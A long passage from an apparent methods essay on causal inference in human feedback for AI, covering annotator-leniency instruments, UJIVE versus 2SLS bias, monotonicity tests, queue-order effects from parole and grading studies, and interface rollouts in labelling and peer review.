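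But the random draw made only the items alike, not the annotators. People who check a lot are probably more careful in general, and careful people may also mark down vague wording or a missed instruction. If the frequent checkers would have rated everything 0.2 points lower even without checking, that strictness accounts for half of the estimate, and the true effect of a check is −0.5. This is the same exclusion error as in the panel example, except that the bias comes from the annotators' character rather than from nerves about being watched.

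The assumption is more plausible for patents because the examiner has no part in what the firm does later. In annotation, the same person checks the facts and gives the rating, so almost any trait that affects how she checks could also affect how she rates. With many annotators, the errors would average out if strictness were unrelated to checking, but the two are probably correlated.

Ratings of poems could help here, with the same caveat as for the panel. If frequent checkers rate poems 0.2 points lower than other annotators, the analyst can subtract the 0.2 from the gap of 0.4 before dividing. I would trust the result only as a rough correction, and a company that can still run the panel experiment should do that instead.

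### Checking that assignment was random

All three uses depend on random assignment, and feedback projects break it in several ways. The remedy is usually to compare annotators only within groups where chance decided who got which item. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the variables that define these groups necessary controls. The US patent office first sends an application to a unit of specialists, and assignment within the unit is effectively random among the examiners working there at the time. The necessary controls are therefore indicators for each unit in each year. Feedback projects need similar controls:

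| Practice | Problem | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill routing | Specialists get different items | Indicators for each skill group, so that lawyers are compared only with lawyers |
| Language pools | Each pool rates different prompts | Indicators for each language and supplier |
| Shifts | Night items may differ from day items | Indicators for each date and shift |
| Self-selected tasks | Annotators pick items they like | A record of which items the program offered to whom |
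| Skipping | Difficult items move to other annotators | The annotator first assigned, whether or not she gave a rating |

Controls can't help if two groups never rate comparable items, as happened with the two suppliers in the NVIDIA project. Giving both groups some of the same items would solve this. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a hate-speech dataset in which 11,143 people labeled about 50,000 social media comments. Seventy of the comments went to more than 200 people each, which put thousands of annotators on one scale. A company could similarly send one set of items to all its English-speaking annotator pools.

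Self-selection is harder to correct for because no set of control variables captures why an annotator picked an item. If the program offered items at random and annotators could decline them, the offer is still random, and the analyst can use it as the instrument. If annotators chose items from a list or wrote their own prompts, the data contain no random assignment.

The controls should be characteristics fixed before assignment. Time spent on an item predicts its rating, but the annotator affects that time, so Chyn and colleagues would leave it out. They also suggest leaving some pre-assignment characteristics out of the controls and using them to test whether the assignment was random. In a feedback project, these could be the length of the prompt or the model that wrote the answer. If lenient annotators received shorter prompts, the assignment was not random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues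 ran eight such checks on the patent data. Only one showed an imbalance at the 5% level, and it was small.

### Why two-stage least squares fails with 200 annotators

In the accept-label example, even if assignment was random and the reviewer saw only the verdict, the analyst still doesn't know any annotator's true leniency. Two-stage least squares (2SLS) estimates it from the annotator's acceptance rate in the same data, and that rate includes the item under study.

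Suppose an annotator accepted 24 of her 40 items, or 60%. Leaving out one accepted item lowers her rate to 59.0%, so including it makes her look more lenient. Leaving out a rejected item raises her rate to 61.5%, so including it makes her look stricter. An excellent answer therefore raises the measured leniency of its own annotator, and it would also have impressed the second reviewer. This makes the instrument related to quality, the confounder it was meant to avoid. The result is what economists call many-instruments bias, which pulls the 2SLS estimate towards the one from a plain ordinary least squares (OLS) regression.

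Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule for its size, which holds when the errors have the same variance for every item:

$$\text{2SLS bias}\approx\frac{\text{OLS bias}}{(1-R^2)\times E[F]}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the treatment that annotator identity really explains, after any controls. $F$ is the usual test statistic for whether annotators differ at all, and its expected value is close to 1 if they don't. With $n$ items and $K$ instruments (one fewer than the number of annotators), that expected value is roughly

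$$E[F]\approx1+\frac{n}{K}\times\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

For 200 annotators with 40 items each and an $R^2$ of 0.02, this gives

$$E[F]\approx1+\frac{8000}{199}\times\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx1.8,\qquad\frac{1}{0.98\times1.82}\approx0.56$$

About 56% of the OLS bias remains in the 2SLS estimate. If the true effect of an accept label is 30 points and OLS gives 60, 2SLS will give about 47 on average. This happens because measured leniency differs between annotators mostly by chance. If annotators accept 60% of items on average, an $R^2$ of 0.02 means that their true rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With rates based on 40 items each, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 8 points.

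Hiring more annotators to rate 40 items each doesn't reduce the bias, because $n/K$ stays about the same. With 400 items per annotator, the expected $F$ rises to about 9 and only 11% of the bias remains.

The patent data show the same problem. The plain regression puts the effect of a patent on applying again at 23.4 points, and 2SLS with an indicator for each examiner gives 23.2. The 2SLS standard error is only 1.6 points, so a researcher could easily conclude that the plain regression was right. The more reliable estimate, from the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), is 17 points, with a standard error of 5.5.

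UJIVE leaves each item out when it measures the leniency of that item's annotator. Without controls, the measure is the annotator's acceptance rate on her other items, and over 90% of the studies that Chyn and colleagues surveyed use a leave-one-out measure of this kind. With controls, the calculation is less simple. If the analyst calculates leave-one-out rates and then subtracts the average for the language pool, that average includes the item's own verdict, so the bias returns with the opposite sign. In the example with 200 annotators, using 40 weekly indicators as controls would produce a bias about a third as large as that of OLS, and the estimate would be around 20 points instead of 30.

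UJIVE avoids this by removing the controls from the assignment indicators first. Let $\tilde z_i$ be the indicators for who rated item $i$, net of the controls, and let $\hat\pi_{-i}$ be the differences in leniency between annotators, estimated without item $i$. Then

$$\hat\ell_{-i}=\tilde z_i'\hat\pi_{-i},\qquad\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_iY_i\,\hat\ell_{-i}}{\sum_iD_i\,\hat\ell_{-i}}$$

If one annotator takes all the items in a shift, the analyst should leave out the whole shift, since its items may share causes of good or bad verdicts. Each annotator then needs several shifts. Standard errors should also allow for correlation within shifts, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise against the common practice of clustering standard errors by decision-maker. Their advice applies to estimating the effect of a label. An analyst who wants to know whether one model would beat another with new annotators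 has to allow for the choice of annotators, as Pandita and colleagues do.

UJIVE can work even with an expected $F$ of 1.8 if there are enough annotators, so a small $F$ is no reason to abandon it. But it only corrects problems in estimation. An analyst who uses checking habits as an instrument will get the same wrong answer from UJIVE as from comparing the true averages of strict and lenient annotators.

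### One annotator strict on facts, another on tone

If the effect of an accept label differs between answers, monotonicity must hold for the estimate to be an average over the compliers. Monotonicity means that a more lenient annotator accepts everything a stricter one accepts. This amounts to assuming that all annotators rank the answers in the same order and differ only in their threshold for accepting one.

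Suppose instead that one annotator rejects factual errors and the other rejects rudeness:

| Kind of answer | Share | Strict on facts | Strict on tone | Effect of an accept label on final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 60% | Accepts | Accepts | Doesn't matter |
| Correct but rude | 15% | Accepts | Rejects | +10 points |
| Polite but wrong | 10% | Rejects | Accepts | +30 points |
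| Wrong and rude | 15% | Rejects | Rejects | Doesn't matter |

The annotator who is strict on facts accepts 75% of answers and her colleague 70%, so she counts as the lenient one. The correct but rude answers are compliers and the polite but wrong ones are defiers. The Wald estimate is

$$\frac{0.15\times10-0.10\times30}{0.75-0.70}=-30$$

An accept label raises the chance of approval for every answer whose first verdict depends on the annotator, but the estimated effect is a decrease of 30 percentage points.

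Decision-makers with the same leniency can still disagree a good deal. Norris (2017) estimated in *Judicial Errors* that Canadian refugee judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree on 13% of claimants. Differences in skill have a similar effect to differences in taste. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency among radiologists. An annotator who can't tell good code from bad will accept some bad answers and reject some good ones, and her acceptance rate doesn't reveal this.

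The interaction of 22.9% in *Two Emojis of Difference* suggests that annotators can differ almost as much in which items they prefer as in how generous they are. The Rasch model for the news summaries similarly assumes a common ranking, because it gives each rater a single severity for all the summaries it covers. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each summarisation system, some raters' estimated severity differed between systems, though many of these estimates came from small samples.

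With more than two annotators, a weaker assumption is enough. Average monotonicity requires that, for every item, the annotators who would accept it are on average more lenient than those who would reject it. Suppose three annotators with equal workloads accept 80%, 65% and 60% of items. If the first and third would accept an item and the second would reject it, strict monotonicity fails. But the two who would accept it have an average acceptance rate of 70%, which is higher than the second annotator's 65%, so the item still gets positive weight in the estimate. If the second annotator accepted 75% of items, the weight would be negative.

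### Tests and direct evidence

Economists rarely see two judges decide the same case, so they mostly test monotonicity indirectly. One test checks whether judges who are strict on some crimes are also strict on others. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, test monotonicity and the exclusion restriction together. If two judges have the same leniency, their defendants should have the same average outcome, because under monotonicity the two would have made identical decisions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use UJIVE to estimate characteristics of the compliers, such as the share who apply for another patent. A share can't be below zero or above one, so an estimate outside that range shows that an assumption has failed. They say this check will probably detect only gross violations.

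Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, developed a test that uses everything in the data that could contradict the design's assumptions. In its simplest form, it requires that as judges become stricter, neither the share of defendants who are detained and later reoffend nor the share who are detained and don't reoffend ever falls. The two corresponding shares for released defendants must never rise. Applied to data from an earlier study, the test rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. It can't show whether exclusion or monotonicity failed.

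Some courts have panels of judges who all vote on the same case, and Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, used them to measure violations directly. They were common when judges disagreed:

| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Strict monotonicity violated | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Average monotonicity violated | 11% | 9% | 4% |
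| Total negative weight in 2SLS | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The last row shows why Sigstad is not very worried. If the treatment had an effect of 0.3 in most cases and 0.6 in the cases that count negatively, the error in São Paulo would be about 0.09 × 0.3, or 0.03. He concludes in *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) that researchers can keep using random assignment to judges.

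He also ran the usual tests on the votes as if he didn't know which ones concerned the same case. None gave good grounds for rejecting monotonicity, even though it was violated in 35% and 42% of cases in the two larger courts. A feedback company should therefore not be very reassured if its data pass these tests.

The small bias among judges also may not carry over to annotators. The judges in one São Paulo courtroom differed widely in strictness, voting with the prosecution in 42% to 83% of cases. The two annotators in the example differ by only 5 points in leniency but disagree on a quarter of all answers, which makes the estimate badly wrong. Comparing only the strictest and most lenient annotators should help, since such pairs of judges violated monotonicity in at most 4.3% of cases.

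A feedback company can often check this in its own records, because many projects, including NVIDIA's, give each item to several annotators. For each item, the analyst can use verdicts on other items to measure each annotator's leniency, then compare those who accepted the item with those who rejected it. Annotators who work alone provide better evidence than judges, who influence each other. In São Paulo, pairs of judges on the same panel disagreed in only 0.6% of cases, although their separate first votes implied a rate of at least 7%. The company needs the raw verdicts, because a filter like NVIDIA's removes the disagreements the analyst wants to count.

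Some of those disagreements will be random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts she had rated. Similar prompts can get different answers, but people are clearly inconsistent as well. A company could ask annotators to rate some items twice to tell inconsistency from a difference in standards. Random slips are unlikely to be concentrated among the answers on which an accept label has an unusually large effect, so they should harm the estimate less than lasting disagreements about facts and tone.

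## Queue order as an instrument

A labelling program that assigns items at random often puts them in random order too, so old records may contain similar answers rated at the start, middle and end of a shift. If the order really was random, the difference between early and late ratings is the effect of position. Using position as an instrument for something narrower, such as tiredness, is harder because several things change as an annotator works through a queue:

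| What changes along the queue | Likely effect on ratings | How to separate it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Verdicts become careless or severe, until a break | Breaks at random times |
| Knowledge of the range of quality | Scores of good and bad answers move apart | Showing some annotators the full range before they start |
| Contrast with the last item | An average answer looks worse after an excellent one | A full shuffle, so that each item has different neighbours |
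| Time of day | Evening ratings differ, whatever the position | Different starting times |
| Mix of raters still working | Averages shift although nobody changes her standards | Comparisons within each rater |

An analyst who divided the fall in ratings by the rise in some measure of tiredness would attribute all five effects to tiredness. It also isn't clear that the order was random in much of the best-known research on sequences.

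### Five circles in every possible order

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, ran an experiment in which the order was certainly random. They showed 240 crowdworkers five circles of different sizes, one at a time. The workers had to place each circle on a ten-step scale relative to the whole set. They earned a bonus for accuracy and couldn't go back. Five circles have 120 possible orders, and two workers saw each order.

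When they appeared later, the two smallest circles received lower scores and the largest received somewhat higher scores. Scores were closer together at the start, probably because workers were leaving room for more extreme circles. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since five circles are too few to tire anyone.

Wang and Pananjady's simplest model of this behaviour uses only rank. If the circle in position $t$ is the $r$-th smallest so far, its score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

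$$y_t=\frac{r}{t+1}$$

The first circle always scores 1/2. The smallest of the five would score 1/2 if it came first but 1/6 if it came last, and the largest would score 1/2 if first but 5/6 if last. The paper proves that this is the most accurate strategy, measured by squared error, for a rater who starts with no idea of the range. (Real workers had some idea, because they gave larger circles higher scores even in first place.) So ratings can depend on position even when the rater is doing her best.

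When the order is random, the average rank at position $t$ is $(t+1)/2$, so the average score is 1/2 at every position. Comparing average ratings early and late in the queue would therefore show no effect, even if the scores of the best and worst items had each moved by a third of the scale. Later positions raise the scores of good items and lower those of bad ones, which violates monotonicity. A more informative test would take answers that other annotators rated high or low and check whether the gap between their scores grows with position.

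This kind of learning should matter less in a long project. Wang and Pananjady point out that people who grade large numbers of test essays from a stable pool gradually learn what to expect. An annotator in her third month probably knows what to expect too, until the company adds a new model or topic.

### Alphabetical order at a university

The largest study of position, *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, concerns student coursework. Pei, Wang and Li used records from 2014 to 2022 at a large American university. The university's grading program, Canvas, sorts submissions by surname unless the grader changes the setting. It can't shuffle them, but graders can jump around the list. Pei and colleagues worked out the actual order from when graders entered each score. Over 40% of the sets of submissions followed the alphabet closely, and about 20% had almost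 no relation to it, an order they call quasi-random.

Submissions in positions 51 to 60 scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjustment for the grader and for the student's background and past grades. In the quasi-random sets the difference was 0.26. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite.

The comparison by surname is more convincing, because the software put late surnames at the end regardless of the quality of the work. Students with early and late surnames differ in other ways, so Pei and colleagues compared each group's scores under alphabetical grading with its scores under quasi-random grading. According to UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), alphabetical grading raised the scores of students with surnames from A to E by about 0.3 points out of 100 and lowered those at the end of the alphabet by 0.3, a gap of 0.6 points.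 The gap reversed for the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A, which hidden differences between the two groups of students couldn't easily explain.

The effect is small. The study's main text gives the change for each group as 0.15 to 0.16 standard deviations, but its regression table gives about 0.016. Only the smaller figure is plausible. A total gap of 0.033 standard deviations equals 0.6 points if scores have a standard deviation of 18 points. With the larger figure, a 0.6-point gap would imply a standard deviation of about 2 points.

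The surname gap also seems too small to match the direct comparison. The average assignment had about 29 submissions, so alphabetical sorting puts the two groups very roughly 20 places further apart than a random order would. In the direct comparison, submissions 20 places later scored 0.083 standard deviations lower, more than twice the surname gap. This may be because graders leave weak or difficult work until last, which would exaggerate the direct comparison but affect the surname comparison less. When Pei and colleagues removed the last 10% of submissions to arrive, the drop of 0.21 shrank to 0.18, so late submissions explain a little of it.

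Graders chose the quasi-random order themselves, and those who ignored the alphabet may have graded differently for other reasons. Pei and colleagues also conclude that grading became less accurate later in the queue, because students whose work was late in the queue asked for a new grade more often, by about 0.3 percentage points. But they defined a submission's position by the latest change to its grade, so a successful request moves the submission towards the end of the queue. That alone could produce part of the pattern. They suspect fatigue but say that laboratory experiments would be needed to establish the mechanism.

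A feedback company could create its own version of the surname problem if it loaded one model's answers before another's and sorted the items by ID number. Any effect of position would then favour one of the models. If the company shuffled the items instead, the same effect would mostly add noise.

However, students' grades are single scores, while most feedback on AI models compares two answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between the answers' scores matters, so a tired annotator who scores both lower by the same amount still gives the same verdict. If she instead chooses at random on a fifth of her items, an answer that would have won 73% of the time wins about 68%. Fatigue would then make the models look more alike without favouring either.

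### The parole judges

The most famous claim about queue order comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. About 65% of rulings at the start of a session favoured the prisoner. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The study suggests that mentally tired judges default to the easier decision of refusing the request.

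This explanation requires that weaker cases didn't come later. Danziger and colleagues said that the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing the details of the next case. Crime severity and other recorded features showed no trend along the queue. Two critics, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, then interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and win less often. They also learned that a board might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but didn't report whether it became smaller.

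Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a similar pattern could arise even if the cases came in random order and the judge was never tired. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A sensible judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, and she may be able to guess the length from the thickness of the file. In Glöckner's simulation, a judge with five minutes left would still start 46% of the cases that end in refusal, but only 12% of those that end in a favourable ruling. Since 36% of all cases end favourably, the share among those she starts is

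$$\frac{0.36\times0.12}{0.36\times0.12+0.64\times0.46}\approx0.13$$

The long cases that a judge puts off open the next session and raise the share of favourable rulings there. The simulated drop in that share was about as large as the real one. The original analysis also left out the last 5% of cases in each session. Glöckner found that this omission, combined with a slight correlation between successive rulings, produced a drop of roughly 15% even if the judge couldn't foresee a case's length.

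Annotators can produce the same illusion by skipping items. Someone with five minutes left in her shift may skip the long answers. If raters generally favour long answers, ratings will fall at the end of the shift even though nobody's standards have changed.

Newer data from the same parole boards suggest that order does have some effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, found that across 804 rulings the chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over the session. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. Hearings were no shorter late in the session, contrary to what Glöckner's explanation predicts, and a decline remained when the researchers dropped either the first three or the last three cases. Eleven of twelve recorded features were unrelated to position. The exception was again whether the prisoner had a lawyer,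 but the decline remained when they looked separately at prisoners with and without one. Officials told them that the prison service had set the order at random, which differs from the 2011 account. A feedback company has an advantage here, because it can read the code that ordered its queue.

Meier and colleagues then used position as an instrument for the effect of parole on later crime. Each place further back lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points and raised the chance of returning to prison by 0.89 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives −0.64, so parole would reduce the chance of return by 64 percentage points among prisoners whose release depended on their position. That effect is very large, given that only 42% of all the prisoners returned, but the standard error is 26 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The exclusion restriction is also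 uncertain, because judges both refused and postponed more cases late in the session. Counting postponements as refusals didn't change the estimate much.

### From pianists' careers to AI answers

Organisers of music competitions often draw the playing order by lot. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, used this to ask whether a high ranking in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels helps a career, or whether the winners would have succeeded anyway because they play better. The order was unrelated to ability but affected the jury's ranking. Across eleven competitions, pianists who ranked higher because of when they played were more successful later.

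The exclusion restriction requires that playing order affect a pianist's career only through the ranking. This is fairly plausible, because few people who book a pianist years later will know her place in the playing order. The restriction could fail if concert agents in the hall also remember late performers better, regardless of the jury's ranking.

In this design the jury's verdict is the treatment and the career is the outcome. The closest parallel for AI answers is the effect of an annotator's verdict on what happens to the answer afterwards. Suppose annotators accept 60% of answers early in the queue and 55% of later ones, and a second reviewer who sees these verdicts finally approves 63% of the early answers and 62% of the late ones. Dividing the 1-point difference in final approval by the 5-point difference in first verdicts gives 0.2, so an accept label raises the chance of final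 approval by 20 percentage points for answers whose first verdict depends on their position.

Unlike using annotators' leniency, using queue order compares each annotator with herself, so lasting differences between annotators in skill or taste no longer matter. But the second reviewer must receive the answers in a new random order, or the answers that came late for the first annotator will come late for her as well. Written reasons should stay hidden here too, since they may get shorter towards the end of a shift.

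The first stage may also be weak. If acceptance differs by 5 percentage points between early and late answers, the analyst would need about 3,900 answers, split evenly between the two, to reach an $F$ statistic of 10, a common rule of thumb for a strong enough instrument. If position mainly widens the gap in acceptance between good and bad answers, average acceptance may not change at all, and this design won't work.

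### Hard items first, and raters who leave

Many labelling programs start with urgent items or those a model is least certain about (a method called active learning). Suppose a fresh annotator would give hard items an average of 2.8 and easy ones 3.6, and fatigue lowers late ratings by 0.2. If the hard items come first, average ratings rise from 2.8 to 3.4 along the queue, and annotators seem to become more generous as they tire. Some programs also update the model as ratings come in, so an item's position depends partly on how annotators rated the earlier ones. If the program recorded each item's priority and broke ties at random, the analyst can still compare items with equal priority, following the logic of Narita and Yata. This comparison doesn't help if every annotator got the same order, as in Encord's tool.

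People who quit cause a different problem. Imagine 50 generous annotators who give an average of 3.8 and 50 strict ones who give 3.2, and suppose that nobody ever changes. The average at the tenth item is 3.5. If half of the strict annotators have left by the hundredth item, the average there is

$$\frac{50\times3.8+25\times3.2}{75}=3.6$$

Comparing each annotator's late ratings with her own early ones removes this difference, but the company still doesn't know how those who left would have rated the hundredth item. If the people who tire fastest leave first, the remaining annotators will show less fatigue than the whole group would have. The analyst could limit the comparison to the part of the queue that nearly everyone finished, or use Lee's trimming method to bound the effect.

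Skipped items should stay in the records at the position where the program first offered them. Otherwise, the items that remain late in the queue are the ones annotators were willing to do at the end of a shift.

### When one item affects the next

Carry-over means that the treatment of one item affects the rating of the next. The usual notation for potential outcomes, $Y_i(d_i)$, rules this out because the rating depends only on the item's own treatment. To allow for carry-over, the analyst needs $Y_i(d_i,d_{i-1})$.

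The effect of order on ratings can be large. In a second experiment by Wang and Pananjady, 50 workers rated ten circles, and everyone saw the five largest ones last. Workers who had started with the five smallest gave the last five an average of 8.99 out of 10, compared with 6.78 from those who had started with the same five large circles.

There is less evidence about text. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 texts in random order on a scale from fully objective to fully subjective. One annotator said afterwards that a run of subjective texts might have led them to look for signs of objectivity in the next ones, and so to rate those as more objective. Gailit and colleagues didn't test this recollection against the order of the texts.

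Carry-over can bias an experiment even when the order of items is random. Suppose that the fact-search panel appears on every second item and that annotators check facts whenever they see it. Checking lowers that item's rating by 0.5 points and makes the annotator suspicious, which lowers the next rating by 0.1. Items without the panel always follow a checked item, so their ratings fall by 0.1 and the measured difference is only 0.4. If the program instead randomizes the panel separately for each item, both kinds of item are equally likely to follow a checked one, and the difference is the correct 0.5. A company that turned the panel on for every item would still see ratings fall by 0.6, because both effects would then apply to every item.

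Random decisions for each item also allow the analyst to estimate the carry-over itself, by comparing items that follow a checked item with items that don't. (An arena that draws models at random could similarly test whether a strong previous model makes the next verdict harsher.)

To test for contrast between answers, a researcher should use other annotators' ratings of the previous answer. The annotator's own previous verdict is a poor substitute because a generous mood raises both verdicts, which can hide a real contrast effect. The direction of the effect isn't obvious in advance. Wang and Pananjady cite research in which court and loan decisions tended to go against the previous decision, while judgments of emotion tended to follow the previous judgment.

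### Repairing the comparison

Researchers can test whether queue order is random in the same way they test whether annotators were randomly assigned, by checking whether item features fixed beforehand predict position. If long prompts tend to come late, the order wasn't random. Passing the test is only partly reassuring. The parole data looked balanced on the features that Danziger and colleagues plotted, but they didn't plot legal representation. Meier and colleagues also shuffled the positions in their data 500 times and showed that the true order had a much larger effect than the shuffled ones. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the decline, but doesn't show that the original order was random.

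If several annotators rated each item at different positions, the analyst can compare ratings within items and within annotators at once:

$$Y_{ij}=a_i+b_j+f(p_{ij})+e_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the general appeal of item $i$, $b_j$ is the usual generosity of annotator $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the item's position in her queue, $f$ is the effect of position and $e_{ij}$ is the error. Including $a_i$ and $b_j$ keeps difficult items that often came first, and strict annotators who left early, from distorting the estimate of $f$. But position and time of day rise together within a session, so the analyst also needs sessions that began at different hours. Even then, the effects of time spent and number of items are hard to separate. In the first parole study, the number of cases predicted rulings better than the minutes that had passed, but the two had a correlation of 0.72.

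A company that has to keep a fixed list can start each annotator at a random point and have her wrap around from the end of the list to the beginning. Each item is then equally likely to appear at any position, but every item except the first one shown still follows the same item as before. This design therefore separates the effect of position from the effect of the item, while largely holding constant the contrast with the preceding item. To measure the effect of that contrast, the company would have to shuffle the whole list for each annotator.

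## Interface rollouts as instruments

Redesigning the page annotators work on can shift their ratings, even when the company reshuffles the queue for every annotator. Companies redesign these pages often and usually record the launch dates, so the launches look like promising natural experiments. There is dispute over what they measure, because companies rarely change only the page. They may issue new guidelines or hold a training session the same week, and annotators may behave differently for a while just because the page is new.

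How much of this an analyst can remove depends on how the company launched the page:

| Rollout | Comparison | What it identifies | What stays mixed with the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by annotator | Annotators with and without the page, in the same weeks | The page's effect on ratings | Anything else the same annotators received, such as training |
| Random, by item | Each annotator's items on the old and new pages | The same effect, with annotators compared only with themselves | Carry-over from one item to the next |
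| Staggered, by team or region | Changes in ratings in teams that have switched and teams that haven't | The page's effect, if the teams would otherwise have changed alike | Events that hit one team around the time it switched |
| Everyone at once | Ratings before and after | Only a change over time | Everything else that changed at that time |

A random rollout doesn't guarantee that the exclusion restriction holds, and an analyst still needs it to hold in order to use the page as an instrument for something narrower, such as checking facts.

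### Hate speech on five different pages

Small differences in layout can change what annotators decide. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 American crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the labeling page, all with the same definitions and examples, and collected three sets of labels for each tweet on each version.

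| Page | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

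Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on each page's labels, using the language model BERT, and tested them on other tweets that workers had labelled on all five pages. The classifiers trained on one-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, with an accuracy of 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Their predictions also agreed less with those of the other classifiers (0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the others' predictions agreed with each other (0.86 to 0.90). The layout therefore affected the trained models, but the loss of accuracy was modest, and the one-screen classifiers did not stand out on hate speech.

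The reason the single screen produced fewer labels is much less clear. Kern and colleagues suggest that workers may have ticked the first option, hate speech, and moved on. That would explain the missing offensive labels but not the low share of hate speech. Alternatively, seeing both options may have made workers overthink the distinction between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the team regretted not including a version with the options reversed.

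An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers has a similar problem. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) found that workers labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech when both labels were on one screen, 46.6% when a separate question about hate speech came first, and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first. Slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, show that the pages also used different follow-up questions. When the question about offensive language came first, workers saw the one about hate speech only if they answered yes, so a tweet couldn't count as hateful unless the worker had already called it offensive. This filter may account for part of the 7.3-point gap between the two question orders.

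The page design might also affect how quickly workers tire. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, reanalyzed the data from the five pages and found that workers were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet offensive than the first. The decline was about 6 points on the one-screen page and under 1 point on the page that asked about hate speech for all tweets first. The difference between those two declines is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence when there are ten declines to choose from.

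These studies concern tweets, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found a similar effect in the comparisons used in RLHF. Rewording the question shifted people's choices towards whichever of three theories of preference the researchers were aiming for. The amount of work a page requires can also affect responses. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) describes an experiment in which annotators reviewed labels they believed an AI had produced. They corrected fewer labels when the page required them to type in the right value.

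Changing one part of a page at a time shows which part matters. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, showed people the same pairs of answers on the same page with and without a label marking the advertisement. Preferences were very stable within each version. Across repeated random splits of the data into halves, reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. These figures are not evidence that the page has no influence, because the annotators in both halves saw the same version.

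### AI feedback for peer reviewers

The large trial at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference, had the same structure as the invented fact-search panel, with peer reviewers as the raters. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system of language models could post private comments on it, mostly requests to make vague criticisms more specific. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

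Take-up was incomplete because 3,521 of the selected reviews, or 15.7%, got no feedback. The system classified 2,692 of them as good enough already, and its comments on the other 829 failed automatic quality checks. Thakkar and colleagues say that less than 8% of the selected reviews went without feedback, but 3,521 is 8% of all the reviews at the conference. Since no review in the control group got feedback, the first stage is 84.3 percentage points.

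The headline result has a denominator problem as well. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews in one group and 9.4% in the other, a difference of 17 points. However, the 26.6% is a share of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, as Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, also state. The system had removed the best-written reviews from that group, and nobody had removed their counterparts from the control group. To find the effect of selection, we need the revision rate for all 22,467 selected reviews, including the 3,521 without feedback. Two assumptions about those reviews give the following results:

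| | None of the 3,521 revised | The 3,521 revised as often as controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of selected reviews revised | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| Effect of selection on revising | 13.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Effect of receiving feedback on revising | 15.4 points | 17.1 points |

The second column is probably closer to the truth. Selected reviews grew by 21.0 words on average. Those that received feedback grew by 80.3 words if the reviewer revised them and 2.1 if the reviewer did not, for an average of about 22.9. For the overall average to be 21.0, selected reviews without feedback must have grown by about 11 words. Control reviews grew by only 7.0, so selected reviewers who got no comments probably revised at least as often as controls did. The 17 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of receiving feedback, but it overstates the effect of being selected.

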